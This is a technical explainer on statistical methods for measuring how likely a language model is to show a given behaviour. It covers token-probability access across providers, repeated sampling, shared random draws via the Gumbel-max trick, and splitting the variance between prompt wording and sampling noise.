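This is the same sum over strings as before, with each string split into its reasoning and its answer. As an example, suppose a model's reasoning texts fall into three groups:

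| The reasoning favours | Probability of such reasoning | Probability of yes at the answer token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.644 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.70. An analyst who runs the model once and reads the answer token's probability will usually see 0.99, but one time in four will see 0.02. Either number looks like a firm tendency, but each is accurate only for the sampled reasoning, and neither is close to the behaviour probability for the prompt.

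Averaging the readings over many runs gives an unbiased estimate of q(x), but it is only a little more precise than counting yeses. In the example, the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is 0.211, of which 0.174 comes from differences between reasoning texts. Reading the answer token's probability removes the other 0.036, about a sixth of the total. Over ten runs, the standard error falls from 0.145 to 0.132.

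There are too many possible reasoning texts to list, so estimating the sum over them requires repeated sampling. Some researchers skip the reasoning instead. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), a paper on detecting boilerplate replies early, inserts an empty reasoning block and then reads the first token of the response. That may be adequate for recognising a type of reply. As a measure of what the model does when it reasons, however, it gives only the term for empty reasoning, which the model might almost never produce by itself.

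### Which services give access

Hu and Levy noted that OpenAI had removed the ability to obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Documentation from the second half of 2026 shows that access to the newest closed models is now narrower still:

| Models | Token probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
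| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude 4.7 and later | None through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Default only |
| Gemini | Through one of two interfaces | Depends on the model |
| Open-weight models run locally | Every token | Any value |

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. It also lists temperatures from 0 to 2, with support varying by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove both settings unless reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. Analysts can read probabilities from the other three models, but only for answers given without reasoning, which may differ from the answers users get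 when reasoning is on.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but it ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. On Claude 4.7 and later models, any temperature below 1 returns an error and values above 1 count as 1. Top-p must stay at its default of 0.99, and without log-probabilities an analyst cannot see any actions that this cutoff removes from the samples. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms the error for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn of it for Claude Haiku 5.5. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values. The release notes also state that users cannot turn off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5.

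Google's 2025 blog post *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. The newer Interactions interface omits them. When LossFunctionary asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the reply was that the omission is intended.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still shows a request to Gemini 3.5 Flash with the temperature set to zero. But two other Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept the temperature setting and ignore it, according to a Google migration guide cited in a developer's blog post. This is worse for research than an error message, because an analyst could report results "at temperature zero" that the service produced at another temperature.

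None of these limits apply to open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run. The analyst can calculate a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position, choose the temperature, supply any opening or reasoning text, and score any string exactly. *Do Stop Me Now* used complete lists of log-probabilities for its open models but had to work with the top 20 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A top-20 list is often enough for a one-word answer, because the missing probability is one minus the sum of the 20 listed probabilities. If that remainder is 0.01, the unlisted tokens can change the behaviour probability by at most one percentage point.

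## Repeated sampling with fresh and with shared random draws

Analysts who can't read token probabilities, or whose model reasons before it answers, have to estimate the behaviour probability by sampling answers and counting how many show the behaviour. This works with any model that accepts prompts, but it is slow, because halving the error takes four times as many answers. An analyst who controls the sampler can often compare two prompts or two models with far fewer answers by using the same random numbers for both.

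### Counting answers to one prompt

The analyst sends one exact prompt n times, with fresh random numbers each time, decides for each output whether it counts as the behaviour, and reports the share that does. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo estimate. If the answers are independent and the true probability is p, the standard error of the share is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.7, the standard error is 0.145 with 10 answers and 0.046 with 100. Halving it always takes four times as many answers. Since the true p is unknown, the formula uses the observed share instead. This substitution is unreliable when the share is near 0 or 1. If a model answers yes 20 times out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, yet a model with a yes probability of 0.9 would give the same result 12% of the time.

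Detecting rare behaviours takes very large samples. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with n samples per problem, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. The study therefore drew at least 16,384 answers per problem, then continued until it had ten successes or 32,768 answers. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from a thousand samples 37% of the time. If n samples contain no cases, we can rule out only probabilities above about 3/n at 95% confidence.

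Some researchers choose n with a pilot. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, asked six models to rate how strongly people from different cultures would express various emotions. They collected 190 answers per prompt, 164,160 in all, after checking how many they needed for stable results. The ratings barely varied between repeats, so a much smaller sample might have given nearly the same averages, but nobody could have known that before sampling.

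Comparing two prompts takes more answers than measuring one, because both shares have errors. Suppose a model says yes 70 times out of 100 to one wording and 58 times out of 100 to another. The standard test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.70 − 0.58) / √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 1.8

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as evidence of a real difference, so this result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 25 percentage points, which is consistent with both no effect and a large one. With 400 answers per wording and the same two shares, z is about 3.6 and the interval runs from 5 to 19 points. Analysts who compare many wordings need a stricter threshold. Ten wordings make 45 pairs, and about two of those would exceed 1.96 by chance even if all ten wordings had the same probability.

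### Repeats across many questions

Studies usually average over many questions, and then repeats reduce only part of the uncertainty. If N questions get K answers each, Miller gives the variance of the average score as:

Var = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / N

Here x is a question's own probability of a correct answer, and E[σ²] is the average variance of a single answer. Repeats shrink the second term and leave the first alone. In the example where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6, so the variance with K answers per question is (1 + 2/K)/3 of the variance with one:

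| Answers per question | Variance compared with one answer | Standard error compared with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

Even unlimited repeats can't remove more than two thirds of the variance. After that, only more questions help.

Real benchmarks can be less favourable than this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. For the median model, unlimited repeats would remove about a quarter of the variance and narrow the confidence interval by 14%. The reduction is limited because about 80% of the problems were either solved in all five runs or failed in all five, which leaves little sampling noise to average away. The models mostly ran at temperature 0.3, and a higher temperature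 would probably leave more sampling noise to remove.

Miller warns against treating all K × N answers as independent, and Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of doing so. When they pooled each model's 495 answers, the intervals for performance on new problems were about half as wide as they should have been. The intervals for performance on the same 99 problems were about twice as wide as needed, because pooling counted differences in difficulty as noise between runs. Treating near-copies of a question as independent causes similar errors. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the standard deviation of a score on 100 mathematics problems was 2.65 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when all 100 came from ten templates.

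Repeated sampling helps more when comparing two models than when measuring one. When both models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so sampling noise makes up more of the variation that remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this noise is typically the larger part of the uncertainty in such paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points for a test that ignores the pairing to detect the difference. Pairing the answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies when one model answers a set of questions under two system prompts.

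Developers often run far fewer repeats. The technical report for an Arabic-centred model, *Jais 3* (2026), describes three runs per benchmark, with almost 90% of results varying by less than a point. The least stable test, with 100 questions, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. Three runs are enough to reveal gross instability, but they give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

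### Errors that repeats leave in place

Collecting more answers reduces only random error, so it does not correct a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of real yeses as no and 5% of real noes as yes. If a model's yes probability is 0.70, the measured share of yeses will approach 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645 as answers accumulate. An analyst who knows both error rates from a hand-checked sample can solve for the 0.70. The problem is worse when one prompt leads to vaguer answers that the classifier misreads more often, because the misreadings then look like an effect of the prompt. Automatic checks with a definite verdict can also have errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 7.3% of runs exceeded a time limit, and the same code can pass or fail that limit depending on how busy the judging machine is.

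The standard error also assumes independent answers, but a service that caches replies may return a stored answer instead of drawing a new one. If 100 replies contain only 20 separate draws, each returned five times, the true standard error at p = 0.7 is 0.102, more than twice the 0.046 that the formula gives. Long answers that match word for word can be a sign of caching, although a model with a very concentrated distribution can also produce them in independent draws.

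A model that changes during sampling causes a different error. If the probability of a yes is 0.9 for the first 50 answers and 0.5 for the next 50, the overall share of yes answers will be close to 0.7, even though the model never had a 0.7 probability of answering yes. Comparing the two halves would reveal this particular change. Zhou and colleagues could not make such a check because they sent their requests in batches and the providers did not reveal the processing order.

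And all n answers describe one wording, so the standard error carries no information about any paraphrase.

### Giving two prompts the same random numbers

Part of the uncertainty in comparing 70% with 58% arises because each wording is sampled with separate random draws. Engineers who compare simulated systems have long avoided this by feeding both systems the same random inputs, a method known as common random numbers. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, traces the idea to statistical work from the early 1990s.

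With two possible answers, both runs in a pair use the same number u between 0 and 1. The first wording gives yes if u is below 0.70, and the second gives yes if u is below 0.58. Any u below 0.58 therefore produces two yeses, and any u above 0.70 produces two noes. The answers differ only when u falls between 0.58 and 0.70, which happens in 12% of pairs:

| Outcome of a pair | Fresh draws | Shared draws |
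|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.406 | 0.58 |
| Only the first yes | 0.294 | 0.12 |
| Only the second yes | 0.174 | 0 |
| Both no | 0.126 | 0.30 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.454 | 0.106 |

Sharing random draws changes only how the answers are paired. The first wording still gives yes 70% of the time and the second 58%, so the average difference is still 12 points. The variance of the difference falls from 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.454 to 0.12 − 0.12² = 0.106. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls from 0.067 to 0.032, and z would be about 3.7. Fresh draws would need about 430 answers per wording to reach the same standard error.

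If the two probabilities were equal, the same u would always give the same answer. So unless rounding on the server shifted the probabilities, a single pair of answers that differ shows that the probabilities differ, but not by how much.

Random draws should be shared only between the two conditions being compared. If a benchmark run uses one u for ten yes/no questions, each with a yes probability of 0.7, the answers are all yes or all no, and the standard deviation of the share of yes answers rises from 0.145 to 0.46. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) demonstrated a version of this with real models. In twelve experiments where every answer had its own seed, Ali found no sign that questions tended to be right or wrong together. When all the questions in one pass over a benchmark shared a seed, clear groups appeared. Models tended to get questions with the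 same correct letter right together, since random numbers that favour "B" on one question favour it on the others. An analyst could easily mistake these groups for gaps in the model's knowledge. To avoid this, each repeat of each question should have its own seed, reused only for the other wording or the other model.

### The Gumbel-max trick

With more than two options, the match rate under the interval method depends on the order in which the sampler lists them. Suppose one wording gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A shared u gives matching answers 80% of the time if the sampler lists them in the order A, B, C, but 60% of the time in the order A, C, B. The order doesn't change the probabilities under either wording. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a small change in probability near the start of the list shifts every boundary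 after it.

The Gumbel-max trick removes the dependence on order by giving every token its own random number. The sampler draws a separate u for each token and converts it into Gumbel noise, g = −ln(−ln u). It adds g to the token's logit, after dividing the logit by the temperature, and outputs the token with the largest total. Here is one draw for the customer-service agent described earlier, at temperature 1:

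| Next token | Logit | u | Noise g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.50 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 2.31 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.85 |
| Ask to clarify | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| Deny request | −1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The agent escalates, although that action has a probability of only 0.202. Over many draws, each token has the largest total at a rate equal to its softmax probability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) includes a proof.

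Suppose a reworded prompt raises the logit for looking up the order to 3.2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. With the same noise, its total becomes 3.01, and the agent looks up the order instead. Since only the logits changed, they caused the switch. If the rewording had instead raised the logit for escalating, the output would have stayed the same. In general, under shared Gumbel noise, the output can move from one token to another only if the second has become more probable relative to the first. Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced this property as counterfactual stability in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*.

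With two options, only the difference between the two noise values matters, so the trick again amounts to comparing one random number with a threshold. The outputs for 0.70 and 0.58 differ in 12% of pairs, as before. For any number of options, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derived the probability that both outputs are option k, when the two sets of probabilities are p and q:

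P(both k) = 1 / (1 + Σ max(pⱼ / pₖ, qⱼ / qₖ)), summed over every other option j

For A, B and C in the example this gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.17, so the answers match 77% of the time, compared with 34% for independent draws. The highest rate any method could reach is 80%, the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each option. Lorberbom and colleagues proved that this maximum is never more than twice the Gumbel rate, and that with three or more options, no method that samples from both distributions using the same noise reaches the maximum for every pair. According to *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024), the Gumbel rate is at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example D is 0.2, so the guaranteed minimum is 67%.

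### Comparing models with shared noise

For a one-token choice between two options, an analyst with access to the probabilities has no need to sample at all. Shared noise is more useful when answers are long or a separate program has to grade them. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested it for comparing models. Their method gives each model the same prompt and the same Gumbel noise at each position, and they call it coupled generation. The saving depends on the covariance between the two models' scores:

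variance with fresh noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance under shared noise

Sharing random draws between two models reduces the variance of their estimated score difference if the same draws tend to make both models right or both wrong, because the covariance of their scores is then positive. If the scores are uncorrelated, sharing doesn't change the variance.

The main experiment used six Llama models from Meta. Three had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were versions of the largest compressed to lower numerical precision. The models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark with a single letter, ten times per question with different seeds. Estimating the gap between the 1-billion and 3-billion models on college computer science to within about 3.4 points took 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with fresh noise. For the most similar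 pairs, the reduction reached 75%. On longer tasks, in school mathematics and programming, only sufficiently similar models benefited. Some of the other pairs had scores with no positive correlation, and shared noise did not reduce the number of samples they needed.

Wang calls fixing the random seed brittle and writes that it works only on the exact same model. The results on compressed models show that this claim is too strong, but the caution is reasonable for models that differ a lot. Fixing the seed is promising for comparing two wordings of a prompt on one model because the weights are identical, although the gain still depends on how much the wording changes the probabilities.

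Coupling can also change rankings. Many leaderboards show two models' answers to a judge and count how often each wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common questions, each with one good and one bad answer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good answer, first question | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the good answer, second question | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
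| Average win rate, fresh noise | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| Average win rate, shared noise | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

Model 3 ranks first with fresh noise and Model 1 ranks first with shared noise, regardless of the number of samples. The ranking changes because a model can win only when the two answers differ, and sharing noise changes how often they do. If a better and a worse model give the good answer with probabilities p and p′, the worse one wins p′(1 − p) of the time with fresh noise and never with shared noise. The better model's win rate minus its loss rate is p − p′ under both methods, so ranking by that difference would put Model 1 first under both in this example.

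A similar change appeared in practice when the six Llama models answered 500 questions from a chatbot comparison site, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. With fresh noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version ranked joint first, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. Ties in their head-to-head comparisons rose by 24%, so fewer wins on either side were due to chance.

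Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that advantages in existing rankings may therefore be artefacts of randomness. This is a fair warning about close rankings, but people who choose between two chatbots get answers with independent noise, so the ordinary win rate does describe their experience. The example shows that a win rate depends on how the draws are paired as well as on the two policies, whereas a difference in behaviour probabilities does not depend on the pairing.

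Shared noise can also reduce the grading needed to compare two models, because a consistent grader gives identical answers the same grade, which adds nothing to the difference between the models. *Scoring What Matters* develops this idea for comparisons in which each grade is expensive.

Sharing random draws requires control of the sampler. On a local machine, starting both runs from the same seed can be enough, since the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a form of the Gumbel-max trick. Outside users of a closed model usually can't supply the noise, and without full token probabilities they can't run their own sampler. Two models must also share a vocabulary, or the noise for a token in one has no counterpart in the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models to work on single characters, but the conversion uses approximations that might alter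 the models' relative performance.

### Long answers drift apart

Noise attached to positions works well while two texts are the same, but the texts can still diverge after a small edit. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name in the first sentence to Maeve and generated the rest again. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original within a few words. With the original noise, it matched for one more full sentence and the opening words of the next, "After a lifetime of searching", before diverging. Lyra ends the story alone and full of regret, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love. Because the random numbers were the same, the new name must have altered the probabilities enough to change one token.

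After such an edit, the new run starts partway through the text, so restarting the generator from the same seed would supply the random numbers for the first position when the run needs those for, for example, the twentieth. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the generator's state at every position and restore it during the second run, which takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. In a larger test, they changed one token in answers to 2,000 prompts. For both models tested, the regenerated text was closer to the original with replayed noise than with fresh noise.

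Answers to paraphrased prompts are misaligned from the start when they place the same word at different positions. If one answer begins "The capital is Paris" and the other "Paris is the capital", noise that favours "Paris" in the fourth position doesn't make it more likely in the first. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, propose recycling the noise. After each draw, the sampler replaces the noise of the chosen token and carries over the noise of all the others, rescaled so that each answer still follows the model's probabilities. A word that was nearly chosen at one position then remains a strong candidate at the next, in both answers.

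The test covered four models and 300 questions, each paired with a machine-written paraphrase. The most effective version raised the similarity of paired answers by more than 10% in some cases, but it also averaged the model's probabilities over several paraphrases, which changes the policy. To measure the effect of wording, an analyst should use the recycling without the averaging.

Divergence doesn't bias the average difference, because each text is still an ordinary sample from its own prompt. It only makes the variance reduction from shared draws smaller or eliminates it.

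### Claims about what the model would have said

With three or more options, the probabilities alone don't determine how the model would have answered on the same occasion if the prompt had been different, so a coupled pair doesn't necessarily show this. In the example with answers A, B and C, take u = 0.4. The first wording gives A under both segment orders. The second gives B if the order is A, B, C, and C if the order is A, C, B. Both samplers match the probabilities exactly, so no amount of ordinary sampling could show which is right. Oberst and Sontag made this argument for categorical choices in general, and it applies to each token a language model draws.

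Researchers choose the Gumbel version for different reasons. Oberst and Sontag wanted counterfactual stability. Ravfogel and colleagues cite precedent in the study of decision-making, where similar models of choice date back to Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. Lorberbom and colleagues treat the choice as an engineering problem and train samplers to minimise the variance of a comparison. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge Haugh and Singal's objection that stability needs a justification specific to each application and can permit outcomes it was meant to exclude. If the analyst knows which sampler ran and has its noise, the counterfactual question has a definite answer for that sampler, but the answer depends on the software as well as the model.

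In one experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They then switched the sex in each record and regenerated the text after it with the original noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most men who became women, and stayed the same or rose for most women who became men. Given enough samples, fresh noise would produce the same average effect, so the average is a property of the policy, but the claim that a particular invented man would have earned less as a woman depends on the sampler.

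The same caution applies to the share of answers that change. If rewording lowers the probability of yes from 0.70 to 0.58, the two answers differ in 12% of pairs under shared noise and 47% under fresh noise. Most of the 47% is sampling noise, so it should not be reported as the share of answers that rewording changed. Even the 12% depends on how the draws are paired. The drop of 12 percentage points in the probability of yes is the same under both.

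## Crossing paraphrased prompts with repeated samples

To separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, an analyst writes several versions of a yes-or-no question and samples each one many times. A single answer to each version would mix the two sources of variation, but repeated answers to the same version differ only because of sampling. If the share of yes answers differs between versions by more than sampling can explain, the model's probability of answering yes must also differ between them.

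### Splitting the variance in two

The law of total variance divides the variance of an answer into two parts:

Var(answer) = E[Var(answer | x)] + Var(E[answer | x])

The law of total variance splits the variance of the answers into two parts. The first is the variance among answers to one wording, averaged over the wordings, and the second is the variance of the wordings' averages. If a yes counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the average under wording x is the behaviour probability q(x) and the variance is q(x)(1 − q(x)). The first part is then the variance of the decoding noise, and the second is the variance of the wording effect q(x) − q̄. Wang applies the same law to benchmark questions instead of wordings, calling the first part prediction variance and the second data variance.

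Take two models and four wordings of one question:

| | Probability of yes under the four wordings | Average | Within-wording variance | Between-wording variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Model Y | 1, 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

For Model Y, the variances within the four wordings are 0, 0, 0.16 and 0, which average 0.04. The squared probabilities average 0.66, and subtracting the square of the mean probability, 0.7², gives a variance of 0.17 between wordings.

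The two models must have the same total variance, because a yes/no answer that averages 0.7 always has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3. An analyst who pools all the answers and sees 70% yes therefore can't tell how much of the variance comes from sampling and how much from wording. Users would notice the difference, though. Someone who dislikes Model X's answer may well get a different one by asking again. With Model Y, asking again changes nothing under three of the four wordings, but rewording the question might change the answer.

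### Subtracting the sampling noise

An analyst observes only the share of yes answers to each wording, which can vary even when the probability of a yes is the same for all of them. Suppose Model X is given four wordings five times each and answers yes 4, 3, 5 and 2 times. The shares range from 40% to 100%, but sampling randomness alone could produce that spread.

By the earlier formula for the standard error, a share based on five answers from Model X has a variance of 0.21 / 5 = 0.042. This is also the expected variance between its four observed shares, although the true between-wording variance is zero. With n answers per wording:

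expected variance of the shares = variance of q(x) + average of q(x)(1 − q(x)) / n

The formula uses the sample variance, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by one less than the number of wordings. Calculated this way, the variance between Model Y's four probabilities is 0.227. The earlier figure of 0.17 comes from dividing by four, which is correct if the four wordings are the complete set.

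| Answers per wording | Expected variance of the shares, Model X | Expected variance of the shares, Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.235 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.229 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.227 |

With one answer per wording, the two models look much the same. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of robustness to prompt changes, splits variance into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variability. It treats its prompt-sensitivity figure as an upper bound on the variance due to prompt changes alone.

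With more than one answer per wording, the analyst can estimate the sampling noise and subtract it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) does this for the rate at which a model gives a particular moral verdict under each paraphrase. It computes the sample variance of the rates and subtracts p̄(1 − p̄)/n, where p̄ is the average rate and n is the number of answers per wording. It sets any negative result to zero. In the example with 4, 3, 5 and 2 yeses, the sample variance is 0.067, and subtracting 0.042 leaves 0.025.

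This correction is exact only if every paraphrase has the same probability. For Model Y with five answers per wording, it would subtract about 0.042 when the true noise is 0.008, so the estimate would be about 0.03 too low. A safer choice is to compute p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) for each wording from its own share p̂, then subtract the average. Setting negative results to zero makes the estimate too high. For a model like X, negative and positive estimates offset each other, so the corrected variance averages about zero over many questions. Replacing the negatives with zeros before averaging would make the model look slightly sensitive to wording, so it is better to average first.

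A chi-squared test can show whether wording has any effect. The analyst adds up the squared deviations of the shares from their average, p̄, and divides the sum by p̄(1 − p̄)/n. If four wordings have equal probabilities, the result exceeds 7.8 about 5% of the time. Model X's shares of 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4 give 4.8, which is consistent with no effect. If Model Y's shares were exactly 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, the result would be 16.2. The threshold is only approximate with 20 answers, but they can still reveal an effect as large as Model Y's.

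These corrections all assume fresh random draws for each wording. If all four wordings share the same draws, Model X gives them identical shares in a one-token yes/no choice. Sampling then adds no noise between wordings, so subtracting 0.042 would be a mistake.

Some studies estimate the two parts in separate experiments. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise from ten seeds on one standard wording and wording effects from 30 prompt variants at temperature zero. This takes fewer runs than a full grid, but the two figures describe different policies, so their sum need not equal the variance of either. As shown earlier, temperature zero can turn small differences around an even split into a complete reversal of the output. The standard wording may also be unrepresentative. For Model Y, ten seeds would show no sampling noise on the first wording and the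 most on the third.

### The same split with entropy

Variance needs numerical answers. If a model can answer "accept", "refuse" or "ask a colleague", any numbers assigned to the three would be arbitrary. Entropy avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities. For a set of answer probabilities p(a), it is:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is zero when one answer is certain. For two answers, it peaks at 1 bit when both are equally likely, and a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.881 bits.

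Scherrer and colleagues built their 2023 survey of moral beliefs around three quantities of this kind. The marginal action likelihood is the probability of an action averaged over question forms, which for a yes/no question is q̄, and its entropy is the marginal entropy. The second quantity is the entropy under each form separately, averaged over forms, which measures how uncertain the model is once the wording is fixed. The third, question-form consistency, is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the forms' distributions lie from their average:

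D = average over forms z of Σ p_z(a) log₂ [p_z(a) / p̄(a)]

Here p_z is the distribution under form z and p̄ is the average distribution. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The first, Σ p_z(a) log₂ p_z(a), is minus the entropy under form z. The second, −Σ p_z(a) log₂ p̄(a), becomes the marginal entropy when averaged over forms, because the average of p_z is p̄. Therefore, with equal weights on the forms:

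marginal entropy = average entropy per form + D

This has the same structure as the law of total variance, and for the two models it gives nearly the same picture:

| | Marginal entropy | Average entropy per form | Divergence D | Consistency (1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 | 1 |
| Model Y | 0.881 | 0.180 | 0.701 | 0.299 |

Wording accounts for 80% of Model Y's entropy and 81% of its variance. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses a ratio of this kind, paraphrase uncertainty divided by total uncertainty, to measure how sensitive a model is to phrasing.

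Sampling noise also biases estimates of entropy, and this again exaggerates the effect of wording. Five answers from a model with a yes probability of 0.7 will sometimes all be yes, which gives an estimated entropy of zero. On average, the estimate from five answers is 0.71 bits instead of 0.88. The marginal entropy is much less affected because it is estimated from all the answers pooled together, so most of the shortfall is added to D. With six question forms and five answers to each, Model X would have an average measured consistency of about 0.85, and with ten answers about 0.93, although its true consistency is 1.

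### A moral survey from 2023

Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting one. The other 680 were dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders. They sampled each model at temperature 1, five times per form for the clear cases and ten times per form for the dilemmas, which produced about 61,000 answers per model.

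Most models favoured the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the dilemmas. Several large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences even in the dilemmas, averaging splits of roughly 80/20.

The exceptions in the clear cases show why the split is useful. Six of the smallest models had high marginal entropy, which by itself would suggest they couldn't tell the better action from the worse one. Three of them, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, were fairly certain under each form but changed their answers from one form to another, like Model Y. Scherrer and colleagues read the responses and found that the changes followed both the order of the options and the template. They suspect that two of the templates were more common than the third in the fine-tuning data. The other three, Google's flan-t5-small and two small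 BLOOMZ models from BigScience, gave more consistent but uncertain answers, like Model X.

The survey calculates divergence directly from the observed shares of answers, so some of the measured divergence must be sampling noise. But Scherrer and colleagues set the threshold for inconsistency at a divergence of 0.4, and a model that splits 70/30 or 50/50 under every form would show only about 0.15 by chance with five answers per form. The difference between the two groups of models is therefore probably real. Small differences in consistency between the clear cases and the dilemmas are less trustworthy because the number of answers per form also changed.

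Invalid responses can also distort the results. If a model gave no usable answer to a scenario under one form, Scherrer and colleagues set its action probability for that form to 0.5. A model that chose the same action under five forms and never gave a usable answer under the sixth would therefore look less certain and less consistent than it was.

These models are long out of date, but the survey is still a useful early example of the full design, in which every question form has enough repeats to separate a model's uncertainty from its sensitivity to form.

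### Dividing a budget between wordings and repeats

The earlier trade-off between questions and repeats also applies to wordings. If an analyst draws N wordings at random and samples each one M times, the variance of the overall average is:

V_between / N + V_within / (N × M)

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this expression for averages over prompts. Suppose the analyst can afford 100 answers, and that Model Y's four probabilities are typical of a much larger pool of wordings:

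| Wordings × answers to each | Standard error, Model X | Standard error, Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| 25 × 4 | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.046 | 0.132 |
| 4 × 25 | 0.046 | 0.207 |

For estimating q̄, one answer to each of 100 wordings is never worse than the alternatives, and for a model like Y it is far better. But that design cannot separate the two parts of the variance, which requires at least two answers per wording. The table also omits the work of writing and checking paraphrases. An extra sample costs a fraction of a cent on many models, but someone has to confirm that each new wording keeps the question's meaning.

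### Generalizability theory

Most studies have more than two sources of variation, because they use many questions, often several models, and sometimes other models as judges. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological testing, extends the same arithmetic to these cases. Researchers use it to estimate how well a score obtained under one set of conditions would carry over to others they consider equally acceptable. A first study estimates a variance component for each source and each interaction. A decision study, or D-study, then uses these components to predict the precision of other designs.

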